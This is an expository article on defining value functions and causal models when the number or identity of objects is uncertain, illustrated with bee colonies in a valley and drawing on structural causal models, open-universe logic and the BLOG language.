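# Values and world models when objects are created, destroyed or uncounted

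## Objects, variables and values

A value function, which economists also call a utility function, is a rule that gives each possible world a number for how good it is. A bearer of value is an object, such as a person or an animal, whose condition or existence affects that number. Often nobody can fix the number of such objects beforehand. People not yet born may or may not come to exist, nobody has counted most wild animals, and insect colonies split and merge. How to write down a value function in such cases is disputed. The question comes up in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, in the theory of causation, and in research on how computers can represent a world of objects.

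The usual mathematical tools start from a list of variables. Someone who builds a causal model first writes down its variables, and the value function takes their values as inputs. This works well as long as the list covers everything that matters. If something that matters turns up and isn't on the list, the value function has no input for it.

### A valley with three known colonies

Suppose a beekeeper cares how the bee colonies in a valley fare. Each colony has a health score from 0 to 10. The keeper knows of three colonies, with scores 6, 6 and 3.

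When a colony swarms, some of its bees leave with a queen and found another colony elsewhere. The keeper can unite two colonies in one hive. A colony can also die, arrive from the next valley, or live unseen in a hollow tree for years.

### Variables, causal models and interventions

A variable is a quantity that takes one value out of a range. The health of colony 1 is a variable, h1, and its range is the whole numbers from 0 to 10.

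A structural causal model also specifies how each variable gets its value. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) starts from the standard definition, in which a model has four parts, ⟨V, U, F, P(U)⟩. V is the set of endogenous variables, whose values the model computes. U is the set of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. F contains one function for each endogenous variable, which computes its value from the values of its causes. P(U) is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

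A small model of the valley could look like this. Let C be 1 if the spring is cold and 0 if it is mild, let S be 1 if the keeper feeds sugar syrup to colony 3, and let b1, b2 and b3 be the baseline strengths of the colonies, each between 2 and 8. C and the baselines are exogenous. The other variables follow from four equations:

- S = C (the keeper feeds colony 3 when the spring is cold)
- h1 = b1 − 2C
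- h2 = b2 − 2C
- h3 = b3 − 2C + 2S

With a mild spring and baselines of 6, 6 and 3, the equations give exactly the scores in the example.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside and lets the effects follow. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe it as making a new model, identical to the old one except that X = x replaces the equation for X. So do(S = 1) replaces S = C with S = 1. In the mild spring, colony 3's score then rises to 5 and the others stay at 6, for a total of 17. If we instead only learn that the keeper is feeding colony 3, we can infer that the spring is cold, because in the original model she feeds it only then. The scores would be 4, 4 and 3, for a total of 11.

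The operation changes an equation but not the list of variables. In the valley model, do(h3 = 5) makes sense, but do(h4 = 5) does not, because there is no equation for h4 to replace. The list is part of what Beckers and colleagues call the model's signature, which names every variable and its possible values before any equations are given. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) uses the same kind of signature to study causal abstraction, which maps a detailed causal model onto a coarser one while preserving the effects of interventions.

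A value function sits on top of all this. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* the model has a special variable O for the outcome, and the utility function gives each possible value of O a number between 0 and 1. An outcome usually has several components, and Beckers and colleagues deliberately pack them into the single variable O, so that nobody can intervene on one part of an outcome and study its effect on another part. For the valley, O is the triple (h1, h2, h3), and the simplest value function (without the scaling to between 0 and 1) is

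v(h1, h2, h3) = h1 + h2 + h3,

which gives 6 + 6 + 3 = 15. One could equally write v as a table with 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 rows, one for each combination of scores. If the keeper is unsure about the spring or the baselines, she can weight the rows by their probabilities and compute an expected value.

*Quantifying Harm* (2022) defines a collective utility model for a whole population, which includes a set A of agents. Each agent has a utility function and a default utility, the level below which an outcome can count as harm. The paper's measure adds up the harm that a policy causes to each agent, and adds a penalty if the average harm within some group exceeds the average over everyone by more than a set margin. Here too, whoever builds the model has to specify the agents and the protected groups before the calculation starts. That seems fine for a driver in a car or a patient choosing between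 treatments, but it may cause problems when the policy affects who will exist.

### What happens to the formula when a fourth colony appears

Suppose colony 2 swarms in May. Its own score drops to 4, and the departing bees found a fourth colony with a score of 5. The formula h1 + h2 + h3 now gives 13. It would also give 13 if the new colony were starving, or if it were the healthiest in the valley, because the formula has no term for a fourth score. One can of course add a term, but the old formula doesn't determine which. Here are three candidates:

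| Rule | Before the swarm (6, 6, 3) | After the swarm (6, 4, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the scores of all colonies | 15 | 18 |
| Take three times the average score | 15 | 13.5 |
| Add up the scores of the original three | 15 | 13 |

The rules give the same result for all 1,331 rows when there are three colonies, but with four they differ even on whether the swarm made the valley better or worse. The valley gained 3 points by the first rule and lost 1.5 or 2 by the other two. Even careful thought about every possible state of a three-colony valley would therefore not settle how to value a valley with four.

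A similar problem arises in prediction. Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that for any causal model of the kind they study, there is a second model that gives the same probabilities for every combination of objects observed so far but different ones for a new combination. Their example is a rule for when a car brakes. In one model, the car tends to brake if at least one of the signals that control it shows "walk" to pedestrians. In the other, it tends to brake if an odd number of them do. Both models also have the car brake for pedestrians in its path. At a junction with one signal per car, the two models give the same probabilities. If a car has two signals, both showing "walk", and no pedestrian is crossing, the first model gives a probability of 0.8 that the car brakes and the second gives 0.2. Someone could tell these models apart by watching cars at junctions with two signals, but watching bees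 would not help anyone choose between 18, 13.5 and 13.

Deaths also cause problems. If colony 3 dies, the keeper can set h3 = 0 and keep using her formula. But 0 is also the score of a living colony in the worst possible condition, so she has implicitly assumed that the two are worth the same. That may be true, but her original formula, written for three living colonies, didn't commit her to it.

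### Closed and open universes

Logic has a name for the assumption behind the fixed list. A logical language contains terms, which are expressions that refer to objects, such as "colony 1" or "the colony in the old oak". Russell (2015), in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, defines a closed-universe language as one that makes two assumptions about its terms:

- **Unique names:** distinct terms refer to distinct objects.
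- **Domain closure:** there are no objects other than those that the terms name.

Together, these two assumptions imply that every possible world contains the same objects, exactly one for each term. An open-universe language makes neither assumption, so its possible worlds can contain different numbers of objects, and two terms can refer to the same object.

Russell illustrates the difference with a family. Suppose a system has two facts: William's father is Bill, and Junior's father is Bill. In a closed universe, such as an ordinary database, Bill has two children. In an open universe, he may have any number from one up, because "William" and "Junior" may be two names for the same boy, and Bill may have other children not mentioned in either fact.

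A vocabulary with two names and one two-place relation allows 2⁴ = 16 possible worlds in a closed universe, because the relation may or may not hold for each of the four ordered pairs of objects. The same vocabulary allows infinitely many possible worlds in an open universe.

If the valley is modelled as a closed universe with the terms "colony 1", "colony 2" and "colony 3", every world contains three colonies, and only their scores can vary. Without domain closure, there may be more colonies that no term refers to. "The colony in the old oak" may also be another description of colony 2 if names are not assumed to be unique.

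Ibeling and Icard write in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019) that theoretical work on causal representation nearly always assumes a fixed and finite set of variables. Russell points out that Bayesian networks, graphs that show which variables depend on which, also assume a fixed set. A learning procedure may discover a hidden variable and add it, but the resulting model still has a finite list. Ibeling and Icard think the restriction is appropriate for many applications, but they also give questions that it makes awkward to ask. One is about aircraft that show up as identical blips on a radar screen: given these blips, if there had been five more aircraft, would at least two have been dangerously close to each other? This question is about particular objects that, as far as anyone knows, do not exist.

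Ejaz and Bareinboim's models handle a number of objects that varies from scene to scene, but not one that nobody knows. They write one rule for each attribute of a type of object, such as whether a car brakes, and apply it to any skeleton, which is a finite list of the objects present and the relations between them. Given a skeleton, the rules produce an ordinary structural causal model for that scene. A car may have two pedestrians in its path, or none, so the rule for braking has to accept a collection of any size, whereas a function in an ordinary causal model takes a fixed number of inputs. The rule does this with an aggregator, such as a sum, mean or maximum, which turns the whole collection into one value. A model of this kind could cover a valley with three colonies and another with thirty, but somebody would first have to supply the skeleton for each valley.

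### Four difficulties

"A fourth colony" can mean several different things, and a method that copes with one of them may be no use for another.

An action can create or destroy an object. When the keeper divides colony 1 between two hives, the number of colonies rises from three to four. She knows how many colonies there were, how many there are now and where each came from. But she cannot describe her action as an intervention, because do(X = x) gives a new value to a variable that the model already has.

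At other times the number of objects doesn't change but is unknown. The woods above the valley may hold no wild colonies, or six. Ibeling and Icard note that observing some number of radar blips is consistent with any number of aircraft. Some objects are also not observed directly. Russell's example is Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from observations of Uranus. Similarly, the keeper might suspect an unseen colony because an orchard sets more fruit than her three colonies could account for.

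An observer may also be unsure whether two sightings are of the same object. A walker reports bees in the old oak on Monday and bees in the chapel roof on Friday. If one colony has moved, the valley has four colonies; if there are two, it has five. Pasula, Marthi and colleagues (2002), in *Identity Uncertainty and Citation Matching*, call this identity uncertainty, which they say arises whenever objects carry no unique identifiers or observers cannot perceive the identifiers perfectly. It can persist even when the number of objects is certain. If the labels fall off the hives of colonies 1 and 3 during a move, the keeper still has three colonies, but she may not know which hive is which. A plain sum of the scores is the same either way, but she would need to know if she wanted to give colony 1 extra weight.

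The last difficulty is that the boundaries between objects can be unclear. Unlike the earlier difficulties, this one may remain even with more information. When a keeper unites two colonies, she may put a sheet of newspaper between them, which the bees chew through over some days. Halfway through, she could know the position of every bee and still not know whether she has one colony or two, because she lacks a rule for counting them. The rule can change the total. Suppose she is uniting colonies 1 and 3. If she counts them as two, they contribute 6 + 3 = 9. If she counts them as one colony with a score of, say, 6, the sum for the valley drops from 15 to 12, although no bee has died.

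### Four views

One view is that a long enough fixed list is sufficient. The list has a slot for every object that might exist, and a yes-or-no variable called an existence marker records whether the object is there. A second view is that a value function should range over whatever objects a world contains, using an open-universe language such as BLOG, which Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) designed for probability models with unknown objects. A third view avoids counting and attaches value to quantities that do not depend on how one divides the world into objects, such as the total mass of living bees in the valley. A fourth view is that a value function belongs to a particular model of the world, so whoever replaces the model has to translate the values into the new one.

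These views differ over whether anyone can list in advance every object that might come to matter. They also differ over whether the number of objects matters in itself or only stands in for something else that people care about. Finally, they differ over whether the keeper, in choosing between 18, 13.5 and 13, is working out what her values implied all along or making a new decision that her old values didn't settle.

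## The view that a fixed list of variables is enough

The simplest way to handle the fourth colony is to give it a variable before it exists. The keeper lists a slot for every colony the valley might ever hold and records which slots are occupied. A swarm then changes the values of some variables but not the list itself, so the usual causal tools still apply.

### Five slots

Suppose the keeper thinks the valley can support at most five colonies. Slot i gets two variables: an existence marker eᵢ, which is 1 if the slot holds a colony and 0 if it is empty, and a health score hᵢ. Her sum becomes

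v = e₁h₁ + e₂h₂ + e₃h₃ + e₄h₄ + e₅h₅.

The first three slots hold scores of 6, 6 and 3 and the other two are empty, so v is 15. After the swarm, the score in slot 2 drops to 4, slot 4 holds a new colony with a score of 5, and v rises to 18.

The model can also represent what causes the swarm and what would prevent it. Let W be 1 if colony 2 swarms and 0 otherwise, and add the equations e₄ = W and h₂ = 6 − 2W. Then do(W = 0), which the keeper might carry out by cutting out the queen cells, keeps the total at 15. A dead colony (e₃ = 0) and a living colony in the worst possible condition (e₃ = 1, h₃ = 0) are now different states. Both add zero to the total, but the keeper can change that if she thinks one is worse.

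She could also use one variable per slot, with twelve possible values ("undefined" and the scores from 0 to 10), and the argument would be the same.

### The relabelling problem

The slots create a new problem, because the model can now represent the same valley in many ways. The colony with a score of 3 can go in any of the five slots, and the two colonies with a score of 6 can go in any two of the remaining four. That makes 5 × 6 = 30 encodings. If the slot numbers are only labels, the value function must give all 30 the same value.

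The sum passes this test, but a formula that counts slot 1 twice fails it. That formula gives 21 if a colony with a score of 6 is in slot 1, 18 if the weak colony is there, and 15 if the slot is empty.

The requirement also reduces the number of combinations the keeper needs to evaluate. Five slots with twelve values each have 12⁵ = 248,832 combinations, but only 4,368 are distinct if the order of the slots is ignored.

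But the requirement doesn't tell her how to evaluate them. Both the total score and three times the average score ignore the order of the slots, so she still has to choose between 18 and 13.5 for the valley after the swarm. The rule that adds up only the original three colonies fails the test, although it may be a sensible thing to care about. To keep this rule, she would have to add a variable that records when each colony was founded, since the slot number no longer shows that.

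Conventions can remove the extra encodings, but they make interventions awkward. If colonies must fill the slots in order, without gaps, the 30 encodings shrink to 3. If the keeper also sorts them by health, only (6, 6, 3) remains. But when colony 1 dies, the others move up a slot, and do(h₁ = 5) refers to a different colony. With sorting, she cannot write do(h₃ = 7), because slot 3 has to hold the weakest of the three colonies.

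A fixed list also caps the number of colonies it can describe. If all five slots are full and one colony swarms, no assignment of values to the variables describes the result. This may not matter much for a valley, since forage limits the number of colonies and the keeper can choose a generous cap. The right cap is harder to determine for people who may be born over the next thousand years.

### Existence markers in databases

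In *Learning Probabilistic Models of Link Structure* (2002), Getoor, Friedman and colleagues used existence markers to predict links in databases, an approach they called "existence uncertainty". In their main example, the model treats a set of scientific papers as fixed and the citations between them as uncertain. Every ordered pair of papers has a potential citation with a yes-or-no attribute, Exists, whose probability depends on the two papers' topics. In their illustration, the probability that a given theory paper cites another given theory paper is 0.005.

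They also tried the method on a database with about 1,600 films, 25,000 people who rated them and 300,000 ratings. Giving every possible rating a slot would take 25,000 × 1,600 = 40 million slots, with fewer than one in a hundred filled. The learning algorithm doesn't have to go through the empty slots, because it can count them by multiplying to get the number of possible ratings of each kind and subtracting those in the database. In the model it learned, the existence of a rating depended on the person's age and the film's genre. This model predicted held-out data better than a baseline in which existence depended on nothing.

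An empty slot still has attributes, such as a health score for a colony that doesn't exist, and Getoor and colleagues mention this as a potential shortcoming. They make every possible value of such an attribute equally likely and independent of everything else, so that predictions can be made without it. A value function has to leave it out too. If the keeper used this model and forgot the markers in her formula, each empty slot would add 5 points on average, and the valley with three colonies would have an expected value of 25.

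This work supports the fixed-list view only up to a point. The markers apply to links, while the papers, films and people are all given in advance. The method also requires a finite number of potential objects, so Getoor and colleagues don't allow a type of uncertain object to refer to itself. If the model linked each uncertain colony to the colony it came from, for example, every potential colony would have potential daughters, and so on without limit. The same problem would arise if it linked uncertain people to their parents.

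### A list without an end

Ibeling and Icard remove the cap on the number of variables. Their models have a countably infinite set of variables, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on with no last one, so there is always room for a sixth colony. In their example, a variable for the position of the 77th aircraft takes the special value "undefined" if there is no 77th aircraft.

Infinite lists can misbehave in ways that finite ones cannot. Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, describe a model with yes-or-no variables X₁, X₂, X₃, ... and the equations

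X₁ = X₂, X₂ = X₃, X₃ = X₄, ...

Each variable in these equations takes its value from the next, and the chain never reaches a variable whose value is set any other way. The equations therefore have two solutions, one where every variable is 0 and one where every variable is 1. No variable depends on itself, even indirectly, which would guarantee exactly one solution in a finite model.

Ibeling and Icard rule out such chains with a time map, which assigns a natural number to each variable. The equation for a variable may use only variables with smaller numbers. Since nobody can count down forever from a natural number, every chain of causes has a beginning. Computing the variables in order, starting with the lowest number, gives only one possible result. The equation for a variable can still take any number of earlier variables as inputs. For example, an orchard's fruit set could depend on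 every colony that was in the valley in spring, however many there were.

An intervention works as it does in a finite model, except that it may fix infinitely many variables at once. The time map still applies after the intervention, so the model again has exactly one solution.

The time map requires time to pass in steps. If a colony's health changes continuously, its health at noon depends on its health at every earlier moment, and there is no last moment before noon. Peters and Halpern therefore propose a more general kind of model, which directly specifies the possible outcomes of each intervention in each set of background conditions, without requiring equations for the separate variables. These models can represent systems of differential equations, but one can't draw them as ordinary causal graphs, so methods that rely on such graphs don't apply.

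They also come with a list of allowed interventions, which could be useful for models with slots, where it is unclear what should happen if someone sets the health of colony 4 to 5 while slot 4 is empty. *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables* (Halpern and Peters, 2021) describes the allowed interventions as intuitively those that are "feasible or meaningful", and its formal language cannot express any others. The keeper could allow an intervention that sets e₄ = 1 and h₄ = 5 together and leave out the one that sets only h₄. It would still be unclear what action, if any, do(e₄ = 1) stands for.

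### Programs that describe endless diagrams

A short program can generate infinitely many equations, which nobody could write down one by one. Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* gives the example of a race between a tortoise and a hare. The tortoise starts at position 1 and the hare at 0. In each round, the tortoise moves forward by 1, and the hare has a 1/4 chance of jumping forward by a random whole number from 1 to 7. The program stops when the hare catches up.

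The program takes only a few lines, but its causal diagram consists of two endless chains, one for the tortoise's position in each round and one for the hare's. The loop describes one link of each chain, and the other links are copies of it. We can still intervene on a single copy. Suppose the hare's positions in rounds 0 to 3 were 0, 1, 1 and 4, so that it caught the tortoise in round 3. To see what would have happened if it had not jumped in round 1, we set its position in that round to 0 and keep its other jumps the same. It then reaches only 3 in round 3, while the tortoise is at 4. To catch up in round 4, it would have to jump at least 2, which has a probability of 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14.

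Icard proves that programs can produce any causal diagram whose arrows a computer could list one after another. This includes many infinite diagrams but not all, because there are more infinite diagrams than programs.

Intervening on a program may not be equivalent to intervening on equations. In another of Icard's examples, Alf is in trouble, and his neighbours Bea and Cam each check whether the other is already on the way to help. Neither is, so both set out. But if Bea had already been on her way when Cam checked, Cam would have stayed at home. A program can easily behave like this, because the timing of its steps matters. In equations with the same variables, Bea and Cam both go whenever Alf is in trouble, so fixing "Bea goes" at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing, and Cam still goes.

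Ibeling and Icard therefore restrict the programs they consider. A program may write each variable only once. Fixing a variable at the value it would have had anyway must not change anything else, which excludes the program for Alf's neighbours. There must also be a computable time map that agrees with the order of causes, and the program must give every variable a value after any computable intervention. They call such programs monotone simulation models. They also restrict the equations to those that a single program could evaluate.

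Their main theorem is that the two classes are equivalent. For every computable system of equations, there is a monotone simulation program that gives the same result under every computable intervention, and vice versa. The program built from a system of equations computes the variables in turn, starting with any earlier variables that an equation needs. In the other direction, the equation for a variable gives the value that the program writes for it when all the other variables are held fixed.

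A program that generates possible valleys can therefore also serve as a causal model, provided it meets the conditions, so a modeler can write whichever of the two is easier. Ibeling and Icard say that their class of programs includes the BLOG program for the radar problem. They claim only that these programs have the right form to describe real causes, not that every one of them does.

### Five more students, five more aircraft

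Icard also shows how to ask what would have happened with more objects. In one example, some students arrive for an exam, and all are prepared. A student is prepared if he or she brought a pencil, or if there are enough spares for everyone who needs one. If five more students had come, would they all have been prepared?

Icard's program first draws N, the number of students, and determines whether some mechanism guarantees as many spare pencils as students. If not, it draws the number of spare pencils at random. It then determines whether each student from 1 to N brought a pencil, and leaves the variables for later students undefined. To answer the question, we condition on the observation that everyone is prepared, change N to N + 5 and run the program again.

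If there is a mechanism, all the students would certainly have been prepared, but otherwise it depends on luck. Suppose there is no mechanism, and ten students lack pencils while twelve spare pencils are available. If fifteen students had lacked pencils, there would have been too few spares, and in Icard's story nobody gets a spare in that case, out of fairness. If nobody knows whether there is a mechanism, observing that everyone is prepared makes a mechanism more likely, and the probability that fifteen students would have been prepared lies between the probabilities with and without one.

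The question about five more aircraft on the radar screen can be answered in the same way. The blips give a probability distribution over the number of aircraft and their positions. One then raises the number by five, lets the program place the additional aircraft and checks the distances. Nobody has to specify which five aircraft are added, but the answer depends on how the program places them. If it tends to place aircraft in formation, a close pair is much more likely.

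Another example from Ibeling and Icard is the claim that the radar would fail to detect some aircraft if there were more than 100. This is harder to translate, because an intervention sets a variable to an exact value, and "more than 100" could mean 101 or 5,000. The modeller has to decide which numbers to consider.

The variable N in the exam program resembles the number statements of open-universe languages. N determines whether student 12 exists. Icard points out that it is not, in the ordinary sense, a cause of whether student 12 brought a pencil. The program represents this kind of dependence and ordinary causal dependence in the same way.

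### What one can prove about such models

Ibeling and Icard also give axioms for reasoning about statements of the form "if we set these variables to these values, this would be true". For simplicity, they assume that each variable has two possible values and treat random choices as already made. One axiom, called composition, is that if an intervention would make both B and C true, then the same intervention combined with setting B to true would also make C true. The example of Alf's neighbours violates this axiom. Other axioms require that each intervention has exactly one outcome and that no variable causes itself, directly or through other variables.

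The axioms are sound and complete, so the statements one can derive from them are exactly those that are true in every model of this kind. If the keeper lists finitely many causal claims about her colonies, either some model satisfies all of them or she can use the axioms to derive a contradiction from her claims.

Deciding which of these is the case is NP-complete. We can quickly check whether a given model satisfies the claims, but no known method always finds such a model quickly. The same is true of models with finitely many variables, so in this respect the infinite list makes the problem no harder. This is because a finite statement mentions only finitely many variables, and we can ignore the rest.

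In logic, a language is compact if every inconsistent set of statements has a finite inconsistent part. Ibeling and Icard show that their language is not compact, using the same kind of endless chain as Peters and Halpern's example. Suppose someone claims that whether colony 1 exists depends on colony 2, whether colony 2 exists depends on colony 3, and so on forever. Any finite number of these claims can be true together, but they cannot all be true, because the time map rules out an ancestry without a beginning. Checking every finite part of such a theory is therefore not enough to show that the whole theory is consistent.

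It can also be hard to tell whether one variable influences another in a given model. Ibeling and Icard warn that this may be undecidable, meaning that no program gives the right answer in every case. Icard proves a similar result for direct causes in more general programs. A computer can try one pair of interventions after another and will eventually find an effect if there is one, but otherwise the search may go on forever. The keeper might thus be able to discover an effect of feeding colony 3 this year on the 77th colony, but have no general procedure for establishing that there is none.

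In a finite model, one can define influence by the effects of all possible interventions. Ibeling and Icard's language cannot express this definition, since it would have to refer to infinitely many variables, so they add influence as a basic relation and give axioms for it too. The language also lacks words such as "some" and "all". If there is no limit on the number of aircraft, one can say that aircraft 3 or aircraft 8 would be missed, but not that some aircraft would be. One can use the models to answer the questions about aircraft that motivate the paper, but the axioms don't yet cover those questions in general. Ibeling and Icard mention this as future work.

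### From an endless list to a value

These results answer the objection about the sixth colony, because they show that we can define interventions over an infinite list of objects that may or may not exist, and reason about them with familiar rules. But Ibeling and Icard's paper is about causation and doesn't discuss values, and getting from their models to a value function takes some further steps.

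No program that always stops can add up an infinite list of slots if a colony may turn up in any of them. Suppose a program computes the total score by reading the slots one by one. With scores of 6, 6 and 3 and no other colonies, it should stop and return 15. If it stops after a thousand slots, it would also return 15 when there was another colony in slot 1,001. The keeper can avoid this by adding a variable N for the number of colonies and filling the slots in order, as in Icard's program, so that the computation can stop after N slots.

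The time map causes a different problem if the keeper cares about the indefinite future. Suppose each year's colonies depend on those of the year before, so that their variables have larger and larger numbers in the time map. A variable for the total would need a larger number than any of them, and there is no such number. She can include the total for the first fifty years as a variable in the model, but the total for all time would have to be a function outside the model that takes the whole infinite list of values as input. If colonies with positive scores keep appearing forever, the sum may not have a finite value.

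An endless list also makes the relabelling problem worse. Three colonies can occupy it in infinitely many ways unless they have to fill the slots in order, and if the labels are arbitrary, the value function must treat all of those ways alike. The axioms don't enforce this, so a model in which slot 77 counts double is logically as acceptable as one in which all slots count the same.

If the labels aren't arbitrary, someone has to say what they mean. "The 77th aircraft" could mean the 77th to take off, the 77th from the left on the screen, or just the 77th entry in the list. On the first reading, the aircraft is still the 77th after it moves. On the second, moving it might make it the 76th. On the third, no fact about the world determines which aircraft the variable refers to, so a question about what would have happened to the 77th aircraft has no clear answer, even though the mathematics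 gives one.

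## The view that values should range over whatever objects exist

If a value function never mentions slots, nobody needs to know what slot 77 stands for to apply it. For example, "the total health of all colonies" refers to no particular colony, and it has a value whether a valley contains three colonies or thirty. On the open-universe view, a value function should always take this form. Applying it under uncertainty also requires probabilities for worlds that contain different objects. BLOG (Bayesian logic) is a language for specifying those probabilities.

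### Building a world step by step

A BLOG model describes a random process that builds a possible world. The process starts with the objects that the modeller is sure exist. Some steps add more objects, and others give objects properties and relations.

Suppose a walker photographs a bee on a patch of clover on Monday and another on Friday. Each bee comes from a randomly chosen wild colony in the woods, and the bees of a colony are either all dark or all light. The keeper thinks there are one, two or four wild colonies, with equal probability, and that each is as likely to be dark as light. In the syntax that Milch (2007) sets out in *Introduction to BLOG Syntax*, her model could look like this:

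```
type Colony; type Colour; type Photo;
guaranteed Colour Dark, Light;
guaranteed Photo Monday, Friday;
#Colony ~ OneTwoOrFour();
random Colour TrueColour(Colony c) ~ TabularCPD[[0.5, 0.5]]();
random Colony Source(Photo p) ~ Uniform({Colony c});
random Colour SeenColour(Photo p) = TrueColour(Source(p));
```

The first line declares the types, which are the kinds of object the model can contain. The next two lines introduce guaranteed objects, which exist in every possible world and have names. The fourth line is a number statement, which adds one, two or four colonies to the world without naming them.

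The last three lines are dependency statements. Each gives a rule for a property or relation, and the rule applies to every object of the right type. Every colony gets a colour at random, every photo gets a source chosen from whatever colonies exist, and the colour in a photo is the colour of its source. (CPD stands for conditional probability distribution.)

In one possible run, the process draws two colonies, with probability 1/3. The first is dark and the second light, with probability 1/4. Monday's bee comes from the first colony and Friday's from the second, again with probability 1/4. This world therefore has probability 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/48. The process can produce 274 different worlds: 2 with one colony, 16 with two and 256 with four.

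Objects can also generate other objects. In *Unifying Logic and Probability*, Russell gives the example of a model of burglar alarms, which earthquakes can also set off. There are between one and three geological regions and between zero and four houses in each. The number statement for houses is

#House(FaultRegion = r) ~ UniformInt(0, 4).

FaultRegion is an origin function, which records the region that generated each house. A region may or may not have an earthquake, and it has zero to four houses, each with four combinations of burglary and alarm, so it has 2 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 682 possible states. With one, two or three regions, there are 682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374 possible worlds.

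Because each object is identified by its origin, only one sequence of random choices leads to each world. A house might be identified as the third house in the second region, for example, and only one step of the process could have produced it. The probability of a world is therefore the product of the probabilities of the choices that lead to it, as in the example with the photos. If several sequences led to the same world, one would have to find them all and add up their probabilities.

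The keeper could use an origin function for swarms:

```
origin Colony Parent(Colony);
#Colony ~ FoundersPrior();
#Colony(Parent = p) ~ SwarmCPD(Health(p));
```

The second line creates the initial colonies, whose Parent is null because they have none. The third line applies to every colony, including those that came from earlier swarms, and the number of new colonies depends on the parent's health. Milch has a similar example, in which each male-female pair produces some number of offspring. Each step adds finitely many individuals, but there may be infinitely many steps, so a world may contain infinitely many individuals.

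### Aircraft, blips and false alarms

In BLOG's version of the radar problem, the radar sometimes misses an aircraft, and some of the identical blips are false. Milch builds a world in five steps:

1. Draw the number of aircraft.
2. Draw the position and velocity of each aircraft at time 0, and then at each later time step, given its state one step earlier.
3. For each aircraft and time step, draw whether the radar produces a blip. The probability depends on the aircraft's state.
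4. For each time step, draw a number of false blips.
5. Draw a measured position for each blip. A real blip appears near its aircraft, and a false one gets its position from a separate distribution.

Steps 3 and 4 are two number statements for the same type, and the origin functions Source and Time distinguish the blips they generate. A real blip has an aircraft as its source, and a false blip has a null source. One can't first draw a complete list of objects and then fill in their properties, because whether a blip exists depends on where an aircraft is.

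Someone who sees four blips at time 8 can add that as evidence. The notation that Milch and colleagues use for this is

{Blip r : Time(r) = 8} = {Blip1, Blip2, Blip3, Blip4}.

This statement specifies that there are exactly four blips at that time and names them. The model assigns "Blip1" to one of the four at random, then "Blip2" to one of the other three, and so on, because there is no reason to prefer one naming over another. The observation introduces the names, so nobody has to define them beforehand.

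Four blips on a radar screen may come from four aircraft, from one aircraft and three false alarms, from no aircraft, or from ten aircraft, six of which the radar missed. An air traffic controller who cares about aircraft could get the wrong answer by counting blips, but she can ask for the probability of each number of aircraft given the blips.

### When the statements fit together

A modeller writes the statements one by one, so it isn't obvious that together they determine a probability for everything. Milch and colleagues call a model well-defined if exactly one probability distribution over its possible worlds satisfies all of its statements. Their theorem is about the model's basic variables, which are the results of the individual draws: how many objects each number statement adds, and what value each function takes for each possible object. A model is well-defined if

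- one could number its basic variables 1, 2, 3, and so on, and
- in every possible world, a finite sequence of draws leads to each variable, and each draw in the sequence needs only the results of earlier ones.

A draw "needs" three facts: whether the objects it is about exist, which clause of the rule applies to them, and what values go into that clause. To prove the theorem, Milch and colleagues go through the numbered variables and always draw the first remaining one for which these facts are all settled. The second condition ensures that every variable is eventually drawn.

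The conditions exclude causal cycles and causal chains with no beginning. Suppose colonies steal each other's honey, and the keeper writes a rule in which each colony's health depends on the health of all the others. With two colonies, neither colony's health can be drawn first. She can fix this by making each colony's health this year depend on the others' health last year, provided that there is a first year.

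As Russell notes, no procedure can decide for every model whether it has such a defect. But there are simpler tests that only well-defined models pass, though some well-defined models fail them. Milch and colleagues' test uses a symbol graph, which has a node for each type and each random function, and an arrow to each node from everything its rule mentions. The test requires that this graph has no cycles, that every "for all" and every set in the rules ranges over finitely many objects, and that no uncountable type, such as the real numbers, serves as an input to a function or as an origin.

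The model with the photos passes the test. In its graph, Colony leads to TrueColour and Source, both lead to SeenColour, and no arrow leads back. The radar model fails because an aircraft's state depends on its state one step earlier, which gives State an arrow to itself. This loop is harmless, since the time steps count down to 0, and the general theorem allows it. (Milch limits the formal results of his dissertation to models without real-valued quantities, so applying them here would require putting the aircraft on a grid.) The swarm model fails for the same reason, since colonies generate colonies.

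Even a real cycle among the variables can be harmless. In another of Milch's examples, a hurricane is about to hit two cities, A and B, in an unknown order. The damage in each city depends on how well it has prepared, and the second city prepares based on the damage to the first. If we draw every arrow that might matter, the arrows run from A's preparations to A's damage, then to B's preparations, B's damage and back to A's preparations. But only one city is hit first, so one of these arrows is always inactive. *Approximate Inference for Infinite Contingent Bayesian Networks* (2005) therefore labels each arrow with the condition under which it is active, and gives general conditions under which a network with cycles and infinitely many variables still determines a single distribution.

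### Two photographs of dark bees

Suppose both of the walker's photographs show a dark bee. If both bees came from the same colony, the probability of this is 1/2, because only one colony has to be dark. If they came from two colonies, it is 1/4. With N colonies, the probability that both bees came from the same one is 1/N, so the probability of two dark bees is

(1/N) × 1/2 + (1 − 1/N) × 1/4 = (N + 1) / 4N.

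| Colonies | Prior probability | Both bees from one colony | Both bees dark | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 = 8/16 | 8/19 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/8 = 6/16 | 6/19 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/16 | 5/19 |

Since the three numbers are equally likely beforehand, their posterior probabilities are in the ratio 8 : 6 : 5. The expected number of colonies falls from 7/3 (about 2.33) to (8 + 12 + 20)/19 = 40/19 (about 2.11).

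The photographs are also evidence about identity. In a closed universe, "the source of Monday's bee" and "the source of Friday's bee" would have to refer to different colonies, since they are different terms. In BLOG, Source(Monday) = Source(Friday) is an ordinary sentence, which is true in some worlds and false in others. Its probability is therefore the total probability of the worlds where it is true. Before the keeper looks at the photographs, this is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 = 7/12. Afterwards it is

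(7/12 × 1/2) / (7/12 × 1/2 + 5/12 × 1/4) = 14/19,

or about 0.74. Matching colours make it more likely that the walker met the same colony twice, and meeting the same colony twice is more likely if there are few of them.

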